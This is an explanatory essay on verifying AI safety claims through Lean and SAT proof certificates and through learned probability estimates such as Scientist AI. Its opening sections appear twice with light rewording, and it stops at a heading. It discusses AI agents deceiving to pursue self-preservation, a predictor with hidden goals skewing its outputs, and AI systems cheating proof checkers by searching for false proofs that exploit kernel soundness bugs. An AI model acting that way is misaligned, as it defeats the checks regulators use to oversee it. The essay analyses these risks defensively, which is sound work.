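# Proof certificates and learned probability estimates: what an outside party can check about AI safety claims

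## Two kinds of evidence for a claim that an AI action is safe

A developer who wants to put an AI system in charge of something dangerous has to convince *outside parties*, such as regulators, auditors or customers, that its actions are safe. An outside party did not build the system and may know little about how it works, but still has to judge the claim.

The developer can use two kinds of evidence from computer science. One is a formal proof, with every step written out so that a program can check it. The other is a probability of harm, estimated by a neural network trained to do so.

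An AI system that helps run a water treatment plant might propose raising the chlorine dose overnight. If the evidence that this is safe is a proof certificate, the plant's regulator gets a file, perhaps a very large one, and a statement that the file proves the chlorine at the tap will stay under the limit. If the evidence is a learned probability estimate, the regulator gets a sentence such as "our model estimates a 0.0087 chance of harm". The sentence is much easier to read than the file, but it is less obvious what the regulator should do with it.

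### Finding an answer and checking it

Proof files are appealing because finding an answer can take far more computation than checking one. For example, the simplest way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051 is to try dividing it by each prime in turn, and 22 primes fail before 83 works. Someone who is given 83 × 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication. The check is the same whether the factors came from trial division, from noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², or from a stranger with a motive to lie.

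The pair (83, 97) is a *certificate*, data that comes with a claim and lets someone else check the claim with less work than it would take to establish it from scratch. The *checker* is whatever reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. Here it is long multiplication, and for a proof file it is a program. The *trusted base* is everything that has to be correct for an accepted certificate to imply a true claim. For 8051, this is only the rules of multiplication and some care in applying them. For a proof file, it includes the checking program and the computer that runs it.

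Safety claims tend to be harder to certify than this because they usually assert that something never happens. Suppose the claim had been that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 82. The pair (83, 97) does not show that by itself. The obvious evidence is a list of 22 remainders, which takes about as long to check as to produce. A shorter argument may exist, but someone has to find it. The chlorine claim is similar because it covers every combination of flow, temperature and demand that the plant might meet overnight.

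### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proofs are about mathematical objects. Before anyone can prove anything about a physical system like the plant, someone has to write a mathematical description of it and a mathematical definition of harm.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a research programme around this requirement. It proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world; for the plant, it would be equations linking dose, flow and temperature to the chlorine at the tap. The *safety specification* formally states which outcomes count as harm, such as a concentration over the limit at any tap at any time. The *verifier* has to show that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the most appealing version of the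 programme, it does so with a proof certificate that others can audit.

How much each component must cover varies greatly from case to case. One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and lack certain classes of security hole, and the world model covers little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and must reject sequences that could help to make a pathogen. Its world model has to capture the relationship between molecular structure and disease, which is a large part of biology.

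Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that bound is about 37%, so the proof would be worth rather little. They also argue that accurate world models must be possible because an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, but I find this argument less helpful to a regulator than it first sounds.

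## Two kinds of evidence for a claim that an AI action is safe

A developer who wants to put an AI system in charge of something dangerous has to convince other people, such as regulators, auditors or customers, that its actions are safe. These *outside parties* have to judge the claim even though they did not build the system and may know little about how it works.

A developer can use two kinds of evidence from computer science to support a claim that an AI action is safe. One is a formal proof detailed enough for a program to check every step. The other is a probability of harm estimated by a neural network trained for that purpose.

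An AI system that helps run a water treatment plant might propose raising the chlorine dose overnight. As evidence that this is safe, the plant's regulator could receive a proof certificate, which is a file, perhaps a very large one, with a statement that it proves the chlorine at the tap will stay under the limit. Or the regulator could receive a learned probability estimate, such as "our model puts the chance of harm at 0.0087". The estimate is much easier to read, but it is less obvious what the regulator should do with it.

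### Finding an answer and checking it

Proof files are appealing because checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. The simplest way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051 is to try dividing by each prime in turn, and 22 primes fail before 83 works. Someone who is given 83 × 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication. That check works equally well whether the factors came from trial division, from noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², or from a stranger with a motive to lie.

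The pair (83, 97) is a *certificate*, meaning data that comes with a claim and lets someone else check the claim with less work than establishing it from scratch. The *checker* is whatever reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. Here the checker is long multiplication, and for a proof file it is a program. The *trusted base* is everything that has to be correct for an accepted certificate to imply a true claim. For 8051, this is only the rules of multiplication and some care in applying them. For a proof file, it includes the checking program and the computer that runs it.

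Safety claims tend to be harder to certify than this, because they usually assert that something never happens. The claim that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 82 is a simple example. The pair (83, 97) does not prove it by itself, and the obvious evidence, a list of 22 remainders, takes about as long to check as to produce. A shorter argument may exist, but someone has to find it. The chlorine claim is of the same kind, since it covers every combination of flow, temperature and demand that might occur at the plant overnight.

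### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proofs are about mathematical objects, not physical ones such as water mains. Before anyone can prove anything about the plant, someone has to write a mathematical description of it and a mathematical definition of what would count as harm.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of research approaches around this requirement. These approaches aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee, using three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world; for the plant, it would be equations linking dose, flow and temperature to the chlorine at the tap. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes count as harm, such as a concentration over the limit at any tap at any time. The *verifier* has to show that the system satisfies the specification relative to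 the world model, ideally with a proof certificate that others can audit.

How much each component must cover varies greatly from case to case. One of their examples is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and lack certain classes of security hole, and the world model describes little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and must reject sequences that could help to make a pathogen. Its world model has to capture how molecular structure relates to disease, which is a large part of biology.

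Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%, so the proof would give little assurance. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would need to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be right, but a regulator needs an accurate model that people can also read, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose that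 the model list a whole set of things a person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against each of them.

The benefit they hope for is partly political. A regulator could read the developer's assumptions and dispute them, and parties who distrust each other could still check the same certificate. They compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which states ratified largely because each could verify what the others were doing. The comparison depends on certificates being easy to check. They argue that, as in the factoring example, checking is easy, because a verifier can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to understand that code but don't need to read the AI system or its proof.

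The definition also allows guarantees other than a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 6 is probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which the true probability, within the world model, cannot exceed. A proof that failure is impossible is the case where the bound is zero. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. But where nobody can find a proof or formally define the harm, their definition also allows an *estimate* of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges as computing power grows. Such an estimate is much closer to the sentence about 0.0087 than to the proof file.

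### Where a number like 0.0087 comes from

A probability of harm usually reflects uncertainty about which description of the world is the right one. Call each candidate description a *theory*: it assigns probabilities to the observations so far and to harm. Suppose there are only two for the water plant. Under theory A the flow meter is accurate, and under theory B it reads too high, so that the same dose of chlorine goes into less water than the operators believe. The weights given to theories before looking at the data are the *prior*, and the weights after taking the data into account are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

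P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

Suppose the prior gives each theory a weight of 0.5, and yesterday's tap samples had a probability of 0.18 under A and 0.02 under B. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability gives 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each product by their sum gives posterior weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If raising the dose causes harm with probability 0.003 under A and 0.06 under B, the overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.0087.

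An outside party can redo all of these calculations by hand, but the result depends on the starting probabilities, which people can reasonably disagree about. A regulator who has seen many faulty meters might start with 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The same samples would then lead to a probability of harm of about 0.021, more than twice as high, even though both calculations are correct. A cautious regulator might also want a *harm bound*, an upper limit on the probability of harm, instead of an average over theories.

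The calculation with two theories doesn't need a neural network. With every theory that anyone could write as a computer program, the sum is far beyond any computer. One response is to train a network, called a *learned estimator*, to output the posterior weights or probabilities directly. Its answer to the question about chlorine is also a single number, but it doesn't come with written products and sums that anyone could redo, as the toy answer does.

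### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most ambitious plan for a learned estimator in AI safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. They worried that agents may pick up goals nobody specified, such as self-preservation, and deceive people in pursuing them. A Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning it would explain and predict but not act. The 2025 design had two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. One intended use is as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause various harms and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

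Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who led that paper, also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. In it, Dalrymple and colleagues list an earlier sketch of Bengio's idea as a central example of their family of approaches, so the two programmes overlap. On their 0-to-5 scale for world models, a learned posterior over theories would be at level 2, or at level 4 if it passed further checks.

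Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system, and the design has changed since. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes an estimator that only gives probabilities and a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to evaluate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest account and sets out the mathematics.

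The theories there are causal models, which are programs that state how each fact about the world depends on other facts and on chance. The prior is meant to be broad and to favor shorter programs. The data are statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. A step called contextualization first marks each statement either as a direct observation or proven result, or as something that somebody said. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes evidence that its author made the claim, and the posterior gives the probability that the claim itself is true. The learned estimator, called the Predictor, takes a question and a context and returns one number, its approximation of the posterior probability. It can do so directly or with a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate and average over. In that case the regulator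 could also receive the statements, as a rough sketch of the reasoning.

This version of the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), for acting and for abstaining. It blocks the action if the predicted increase reaches a threshold that people have set in advance. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.005 if the chlorine dose is left alone and 0.0087 if it is changed. The change adds about 0.56 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it and a threshold of 1 would allow it. The rule depends on abstaining being the cautious choice, which it might not be in a plant that is already underdosing its water.

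Most of the July paper concerns a different danger, that the Predictor itself might acquire hidden goals and distort its answers to serve them. The main defence is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and the second is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also say that experiments could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but could not certify it on their own.

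The paper acknowledges other limits. Its standard of safety is the posterior, which may miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The argument for accuracy assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and the paper lists requirements for contextualization without giving an algorithm. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise presents the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

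LawZero is still building the system. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' models.

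### What the outside party has to believe

Both programmes rely on the idea that an untrusted party may propose an answer as long as a trusted one checks it. Fornasiere and colleagues draw this parallel, in which the generator corresponds to the untrusted prover and the estimator to the limited but trustworthy verifier. But the verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind for formal proofs can be a few hundred lines of code, which a regulator could hire someone to read. The estimator is a trained neural network, and the regulator would learn very little from reading it line by line. The regulator may be able to gain confidence in it in other ways, such as testing it on questions with known answers or asking for a proof about part of what it does.

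To rely on the proof file, the regulator of the water plant must trust, without checking, at least the checker and the match between the equations and the actual plant. To rely on the number, the regulator must trust at least the prior, the data, and the closeness of the network's output to the true posterior. A bad definition of harm would make either kind of evidence unreliable. LawZero describes the predictions of Scientist AI as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", and for someone outside the organization the practical question is which of the assumptions behind the number can be verified, by whom, and with how much effort.

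## How a small kernel checks a proof, and how kernels fail

A regulator who receives a proof file about the water plant needs a program to check it. AI systems that do mathematics usually use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. According to Lean slides from June 2026, its main library, Mathlib, contains more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors.

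Lean is a large program that any user can extend, but only a small part of it, the *kernel*, determines whether a proof is valid. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of the system. The kernel accepts only a very simple language, and the rest of Lean translates what users write into that language.

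### One theorem from script to verdict

An author who wants to prove that 1 + 1 = 2 can do it in one line:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The text before `:=` names and states the theorem, and `by rfl` is the proof script. Here `rfl`, short for reflexivity, is a *tactic*, a small program that tries to build a proof. If it succeeds, it produces a *proof term*, an expression in the kernel's simple language.

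Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 2 is "natural number", and the type of a proof term is the statement it proves. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the theorem. In this example the term is `Eq.refl 2`, which has the type 2 = 2. The theorem is 1 + 1 = 2, so the two don't match as text and the kernel has to unfold the definition of addition. That definition has two rules: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* plus the successor of *n* is the successor of *a* + *n*. The number 1 is the successor of 0, so 1 + 1 becomes the successor of 1 + 0. By the first rule, this is the successor of 1, which is 2. The theorem is now 2 = 2, which matches the type of the term, so the kernel accepts the proof.

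Suppose a tactic, through a bug or by design, produced `Eq.refl 3` as a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. The kernel would infer that the term has type 3 = 3, reduce 1 + 1 to 2, fail to match 2 with 3, and reject the proof. The regulator therefore doesn't need to trust the tactic, or the person or AI system that chose it.

The kernel would check a proof about chlorine the same way, but the term would be far larger and the comparison step much harder. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes how Lean handles that step. In the worst case a comparison could take an astronomically long time, so the kernel relies on shortcuts, such as storing earlier results and trying to match the parts of two expressions before unfolding their definitions. It also has built-in arithmetic, so it doesn't count up from zero. The shortcuts sometimes fail to match two equal expressions, which at worst makes the kernel reject a valid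 proof. A shortcut that matched two unequal expressions could make it accept a false theorem.

### Keeping the proof, or only the theorem

Lean keeps the proof term, so an outside party can check it with a different program. Some other proof assistants discard the proof as they check it. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares the two designs.

A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it stores the full low-level proof and a small independent program can check that proof without the author's script. Someone who distrusts the author can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. Lean and related systems, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), work this way.

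The drawback of storing a proof is its size. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a shared computer that could address little more than a megabyte of memory, and stored proofs soon filled that memory. Milner's idea for the next version, Edinburgh LCF, was to perform each step of a proof without recording it and keep only the resulting theorem. The programming language protects the data type "theorem" so that only the functions for axioms and rules of inference can create a value of that type. A tactic can call those functions in any order, but it can't make a theorem without them. The proof assistant Isabelle still uses this *LCF architecture*.

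Both designs concentrate trust in a small kernel, but an LCF system doesn't produce a certificate that an outside party can check. The plant's regulator could rerun the developer's script on a fresh copy of the same proof assistant, but would then have to trust that assistant's kernel. If the proof is stored, the regulator can choose which checker to use.

Paulson isn't convinced that independent checking matters as much as supporters of the de Bruijn criterion think. An independent checker is still code, and a skeptical mathematician may prefer a proof script written clearly enough to read. A readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, because the proof then takes unexpected steps. Paulson also considers a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. In 2022 Paulson thought it somewhat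 paranoid to design proof assistants to guard against such a person.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

The official Lean manual now advises that kind of caution. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed proofs by AI systems in the malicious category. For an honest proof, checking for the two blue ticks beside the theorem in the editor is normally enough.

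A malicious author has more options, because tactics are programs that Lean runs while it builds a proof. They can change files on the computer or how Lean interprets the theorem's statement. For high-risk cases, the manual therefore recommends a separate tool, Lean's *Comparator*. To use it, the regulator writes the chlorine theorem in a trusted "challenge" file and leaves the proof blank. The developer then supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof.

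Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop the developer's code from reaching anything else. It then writes an export file, which lists the definitions, statements and proof terms as plain data. It checks that the developer's theorem and every definition it uses are the same as the regulator's, and that the proof uses only axioms the regulator allows. Finally, it has the kernel check the exported material. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post about attacks on Lean, emphasizes that the export file contains no code to run. A malicious author can therefore get past this point only with the proof term.

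The regulator can also turn on a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. A false proof then has to get past both kernels. The regulator still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and Comparator's code, and must have written a theorem that correctly expresses the claim it wants proved.

### What a check costs

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and times Lean checkers, gives a good idea of the cost. Its largest test is the whole of Mathlib, a 5.9 GB export file. Another is a 1.5 GB file of proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe the flow of fluids. These were the results on 28 November 2026:

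| Checker | Written in | Mathlib | Navier–Stokes and Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 seconds | about 16 seconds |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | wrongly rejected |

The times are in virtual CPU time. The site counts the instructions a checker executes and assumes six billion per second, so the speed of a particular machine doesn't affect the comparison. The official kernel needed 9.9 GB of memory for Mathlib, and nano-lean, the fastest of the independent kernels, 5.0 GB. A regulator could run any of these kernels on a good ordinary computer.

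Even a short proof can take a lot of computation to check, because it can require the kernel to calculate an enormous number. In August the Lean developers set a default limit of 128 MB on the size of such numbers, partly to stop malicious files from using up a checker's time and memory.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

A *soundness bug* in a kernel lets it accept a false statement. Researchers usually demonstrate one with a proof of the proposition False. In Lean's logic every statement follows from False, so someone with such a proof could prove both that the chlorine will stay under the limit and that it won't.

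AI systems found many of these bugs in 2026. In March, Stérin reported seven in Rocq, found with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Patrick Hulin found one in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel rejected ordinary definitions and theorems that contained stray variables, but it didn't apply the same check to "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides. The developers fixed this in Lean 4.32.1 on 22 July. An attacker needed to run code in the same process as the kernel to exploit the bug, so Comparator's users were safe from it.

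On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you will always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes, the official kernel failed to check the types of certain arguments in *nested inductive types*, which are data types defined partly in terms of other data types that contain them. Nanoda did check those arguments, but the week-old copy had a different bug. It did not check the name of a type when a proof extracted one field from a structure.

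Kumar's proof exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda gap, and a fix for it had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean gap. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. The release note for Lean 4.32.2 confirms that the bug could get past Comparator, and advises anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

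The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean 4.33.0, from 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes, some of which fix bugs while others only add protection. Besides the Collatz fix, one change fixed another flaw that affected Comparator's users. The kernel had sometimes failed to recognize that a type might turn out to be a proposition, which Lean has to treat differently from ordinary data.

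Lean 4.33.1 followed on 21 August and fixed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

One of these bugs was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. If the calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the answer as no instead of rejecting the input. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The developers believe Lean4Lean, a third kernel, doesn't have this bug. They also found a copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the official kernel and had to fix it separately.

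Another flaw involved stored comparisons. If the kernel had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as a match, even if a direct comparison would have failed. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on earlier ones. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this flaw, and nanoda caught both.

The remaining bug was in the software beneath the kernel. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter that tracks memory use could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime system were unaffected. The same release required a newer version of GMP, the library that does Lean's arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. The trusted base of a Lean proof therefore includes quite a lot of code outside the kernel.

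According to the September release notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three routes required deliberately constructed input. Mathematicians checking their own work therefore had little reason to worry, but a regulator who receives proofs from a developer's AI system has more, because the system may have had a strong incentive to get a proof accepted.

Proof assistants other than Lean have had such problems too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson says people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

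### Would more kernels help?

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three ways to address doubts about a kernel: recheck the certificate with an independent verifier, prove the kernel correct, or keep the kernel small enough for people to check. Lean has moved away from keeping its kernel that small. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel in its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic for large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in operations for extracting fields, largely to improve performance, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs. Several of the 2026 bugs were in the same areas.

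The Lean developers have put a lot of effort into independent kernels. The Arena had 36 entries in late November, including ones in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, though some were different builds of the same program. If kernels failed independently, a false proof that got past one would seldom get past another, and a regulator could gain a lot of confidence by running several.

But there are two reasons to expect related failures. First, programmers who write a new kernel often use the official one as a guide. Carneiro's Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. Second, the post on soundness bugs suggests a deeper cause in Lean's lack of a complete mathematical specification of its logic. Without one, the rules are in practice whatever the official kernel accepts. The Arena sets no expected answer for 30 tests of corner cases that a kernel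 may reasonably accept or reject, and the kernels disagree on many of them.

The other reason is that an attacker can choose which proof to submit. All these kernels are public, so an AI system can test false proofs in private until it finds one that passes them all. Kumar's proof got through even though the two bugs were unrelated. The relevant number for a regulator is the chance that *some* false proof passes every kernel in use, which could be much higher than the chance that a typical one does.

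Even so, nanoda stopped both exploits of the stored comparisons, and an up-to-date copy would have stopped the Collatz proof. If the developers are right about Lean4Lean, it would have stopped the false proof that got past the official kernel and nanoda in August. A regulator who required current versions of all three kernels to agree would probably not have been fooled in any of these cases. But Lean4Lean also rejects the valid Navier–Stokes and Euler proof, so this regulator would sometimes reject valid proofs or need an expert to work out which kernel was wrong.

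Public tests help new kernels avoid old mistakes. The Arena has 97 invalid proofs that every kernel should reject. The official kernel rejects all of them, but nine of the 36 entries accept at least one. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a kernel is free of bugs nobody has thought of. Carneiro, writing about testing in general, says that soundness bugs tend to be in places the developers didn't test because the possible error hadn't occurred to them.

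A proof that the kernel is correct could cover those places too. Lean4Lean is written in Lean so that Carneiro and others can attempt such a proof, and they have verified the main body of the type checker. The work has exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. Carneiro couldn't prove that one function was correct, and traced the problem to a counter whose overflow check printed an error message but let the program continue with a wrong value.

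The verification of Lean4Lean doesn't yet cover inductive types, field extraction or the function that adds new declarations, and a kernel is unusable without that function. The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, so the verified part of Lean4Lean could not have prevented it. Kumar's company uses Candle, a different system with a verified checker. For Lean, Joachim Breitner is developing an approach that takes less effort, which translates inductive types into simpler ones and checks the translation. This check caught both exploits of the stored comparisons.

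People who know Lean well disagree about how much this should reassure an outside party. Max and Thomas, who wrote the post on soundness bugs, have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users before they find that it is flawed. Max expects this to happen because developers train AI systems by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, which often produces models that cheat. Thomas, who writes Lean tools for a living, also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks experts would expose such a proof quickly. The false Collatz proof, for example, produces an error if someone writes out the bad definition as ordinary Lean source code. That is good evidence about proofs that experts have a reason to examine, but a regulator may receive thousands of dull proofs about chlorine that nobody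 else will ever look at.

The developers' speed is more reassuring. They pushed a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report on 28 July, but Kumar had published the proof three days earlier, and nobody can say whether anyone else knew about the bug before then. The fix also doesn't recheck proofs that the old kernel has already accepted. An outside party who has kept the export files can run them again on the new version, which takes about 11 minutes for something as large as the Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs.

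## How SAT and SMT solvers write proofs that others can check

A person writing a Lean proof usually chooses its steps. Engineers who want to know whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state, or whether a program leaks a secret key through its timing, often use a *solver* instead. A solver takes the whole question as a formula and searches for the answer on its own. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern solvers run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Subtle bugs are likely in programs of that size. The water plant's regulator can't review that much code, so the solver has to write a proof that a much smaller program can check.

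### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

A *SAT solver* works on formulas whose variables can only be true or false. The formula is a list of *clauses*, such as "x or not y", and the solver has to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If one does, the formula is *satisfiable*.

Suppose an engineer writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some combination of valve and pump settings lets the chlorine go over the limit. If the solver finds such a combination, it prints the settings, and anyone can check that they make every clause true. If it returns "unsatisfiable", that means no such combination exists, but the solver has no settings to print.

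A proof that no solution exists can be far larger than a solution. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the numbers from 1 to *n* can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, meaning three numbers with a² + b² = c². A split exists for *n* = 7824, and a computer can check it in a second, but the proof that none exists for *n* = 7825 took up almost 200 terabytes.

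Some unsatisfiable formulas probably have no short proof in any format. As Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp explain in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), short certificates for every unsatisfiable formula would contradict the widely held belief that NP and coNP are different. In practice, the solver records a trace of its reasoning, which can be roughly as long as the search.

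### A refutation in two steps

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates such a trace with four clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each of the four possible choices of values for x and y makes one of these clauses false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Trying every choice is hopeless for a formula with hundreds of variables, but a proof can be much shorter than the list of choices. Here it has two steps:

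- Step 5 adds the clause x, with the hints 1, 2.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hints 5, 3, 4.

To check step 5, the checker assumes the opposite of the new clause, that x is false. Clause 1 then has only y left, so y must be true. But clause 2 holds only if x is true or y is false, so the assumption leads to a contradiction. Therefore x must be true, and the checker adds the new clause to the list as clause 5.

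Step 6 adds the empty clause, which has no parts. A clause is true only when at least one of its parts is true, so the empty clause is always false, and any formula that implies it is unsatisfiable. This time the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true. That makes clause 4 false, which completes the proof.

Computer scientists call this check *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP. A unit is a clause with only one possibility left, propagation means following the values that units force, and "reverse" refers to the assumption that the new clause is false.

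### DRAT, LRAT and the hints

If x is variable 1 and y is variable 2, the proof in the LRAT format is a file with two lines:

`5 1 0 1 2 0`
`6 0 5 3 4 0`

Each line has the number of the new clause, its contents, a zero, the hints and another zero. In the older DRAT format, the same proof is `1 0` and `0`, without the numbers and hints. Heule (2016) explains in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* that DRAT was designed partly to make proofs easy to write, so that many solvers would support it. The SAT competitions adopted DRAT, with drat-trim as the standard checker.

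Leaving out hints makes more work for the checker, which has to search the formula for clauses that have become units, and a single step may need thousands of them. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT to remove this search. The checker looks only at the clauses in the hints, in the order given, and rejects the step if they don't lead to a contradiction.

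The program that supplies the hints doesn't have to be trusted, since bad hints only make the checker reject the proof. It could even start from a faulty DRAT proof and happen to produce a correct LRAT one. Some solvers, such as CaDiCaL, now write LRAT directly.

LRAT grew out of a simpler format called GRIT, for which Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp published a complete checker in 25 lines of Python. Their optimized C version checked 280 proofs from SAT competitions in 14 minutes, while drat-trim needed more than a day to check the same proofs in DRAT. The 14 minutes exclude the time a modified drat-trim had already spent finding the hints. This is still the right division of work for a regulator, because the developer can do the search once and everyone else can check the result quickly.

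Both formats also allow steps that don't follow from the formula. In the Pythagorean problem, the two groups are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues put the number 2520 in the first group. The problem doesn't require this, but if any split works, so does the same split with the groups swapped, and one of the two has 2520 in the first group. DRAT can justify this step, with some effort, using a rule called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). The rule permits a new clause if it can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The checker picks one part of the new clause and examines every existing clause that contains the opposite of that part.

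The D in DRAT stands for deletion. Solvers produce huge numbers of clauses and discard most of them, and a checker that kept them all would soon run out of memory. After step 5 in the example, the line `5 d 1 2 0` would delete clauses 1 and 2, which step 6 doesn't need. The checker doesn't have to verify deletions, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

Whether a RAT step is valid depends on which clauses are present, so deletions can still affect later RAT steps. To save time, drat-trim ignores deletions of unit clauses. Heule notes that this can make a valid proof invalid or an invalid one valid, so drat-trim prints a warning when it ignores one.

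### Proofs by counting

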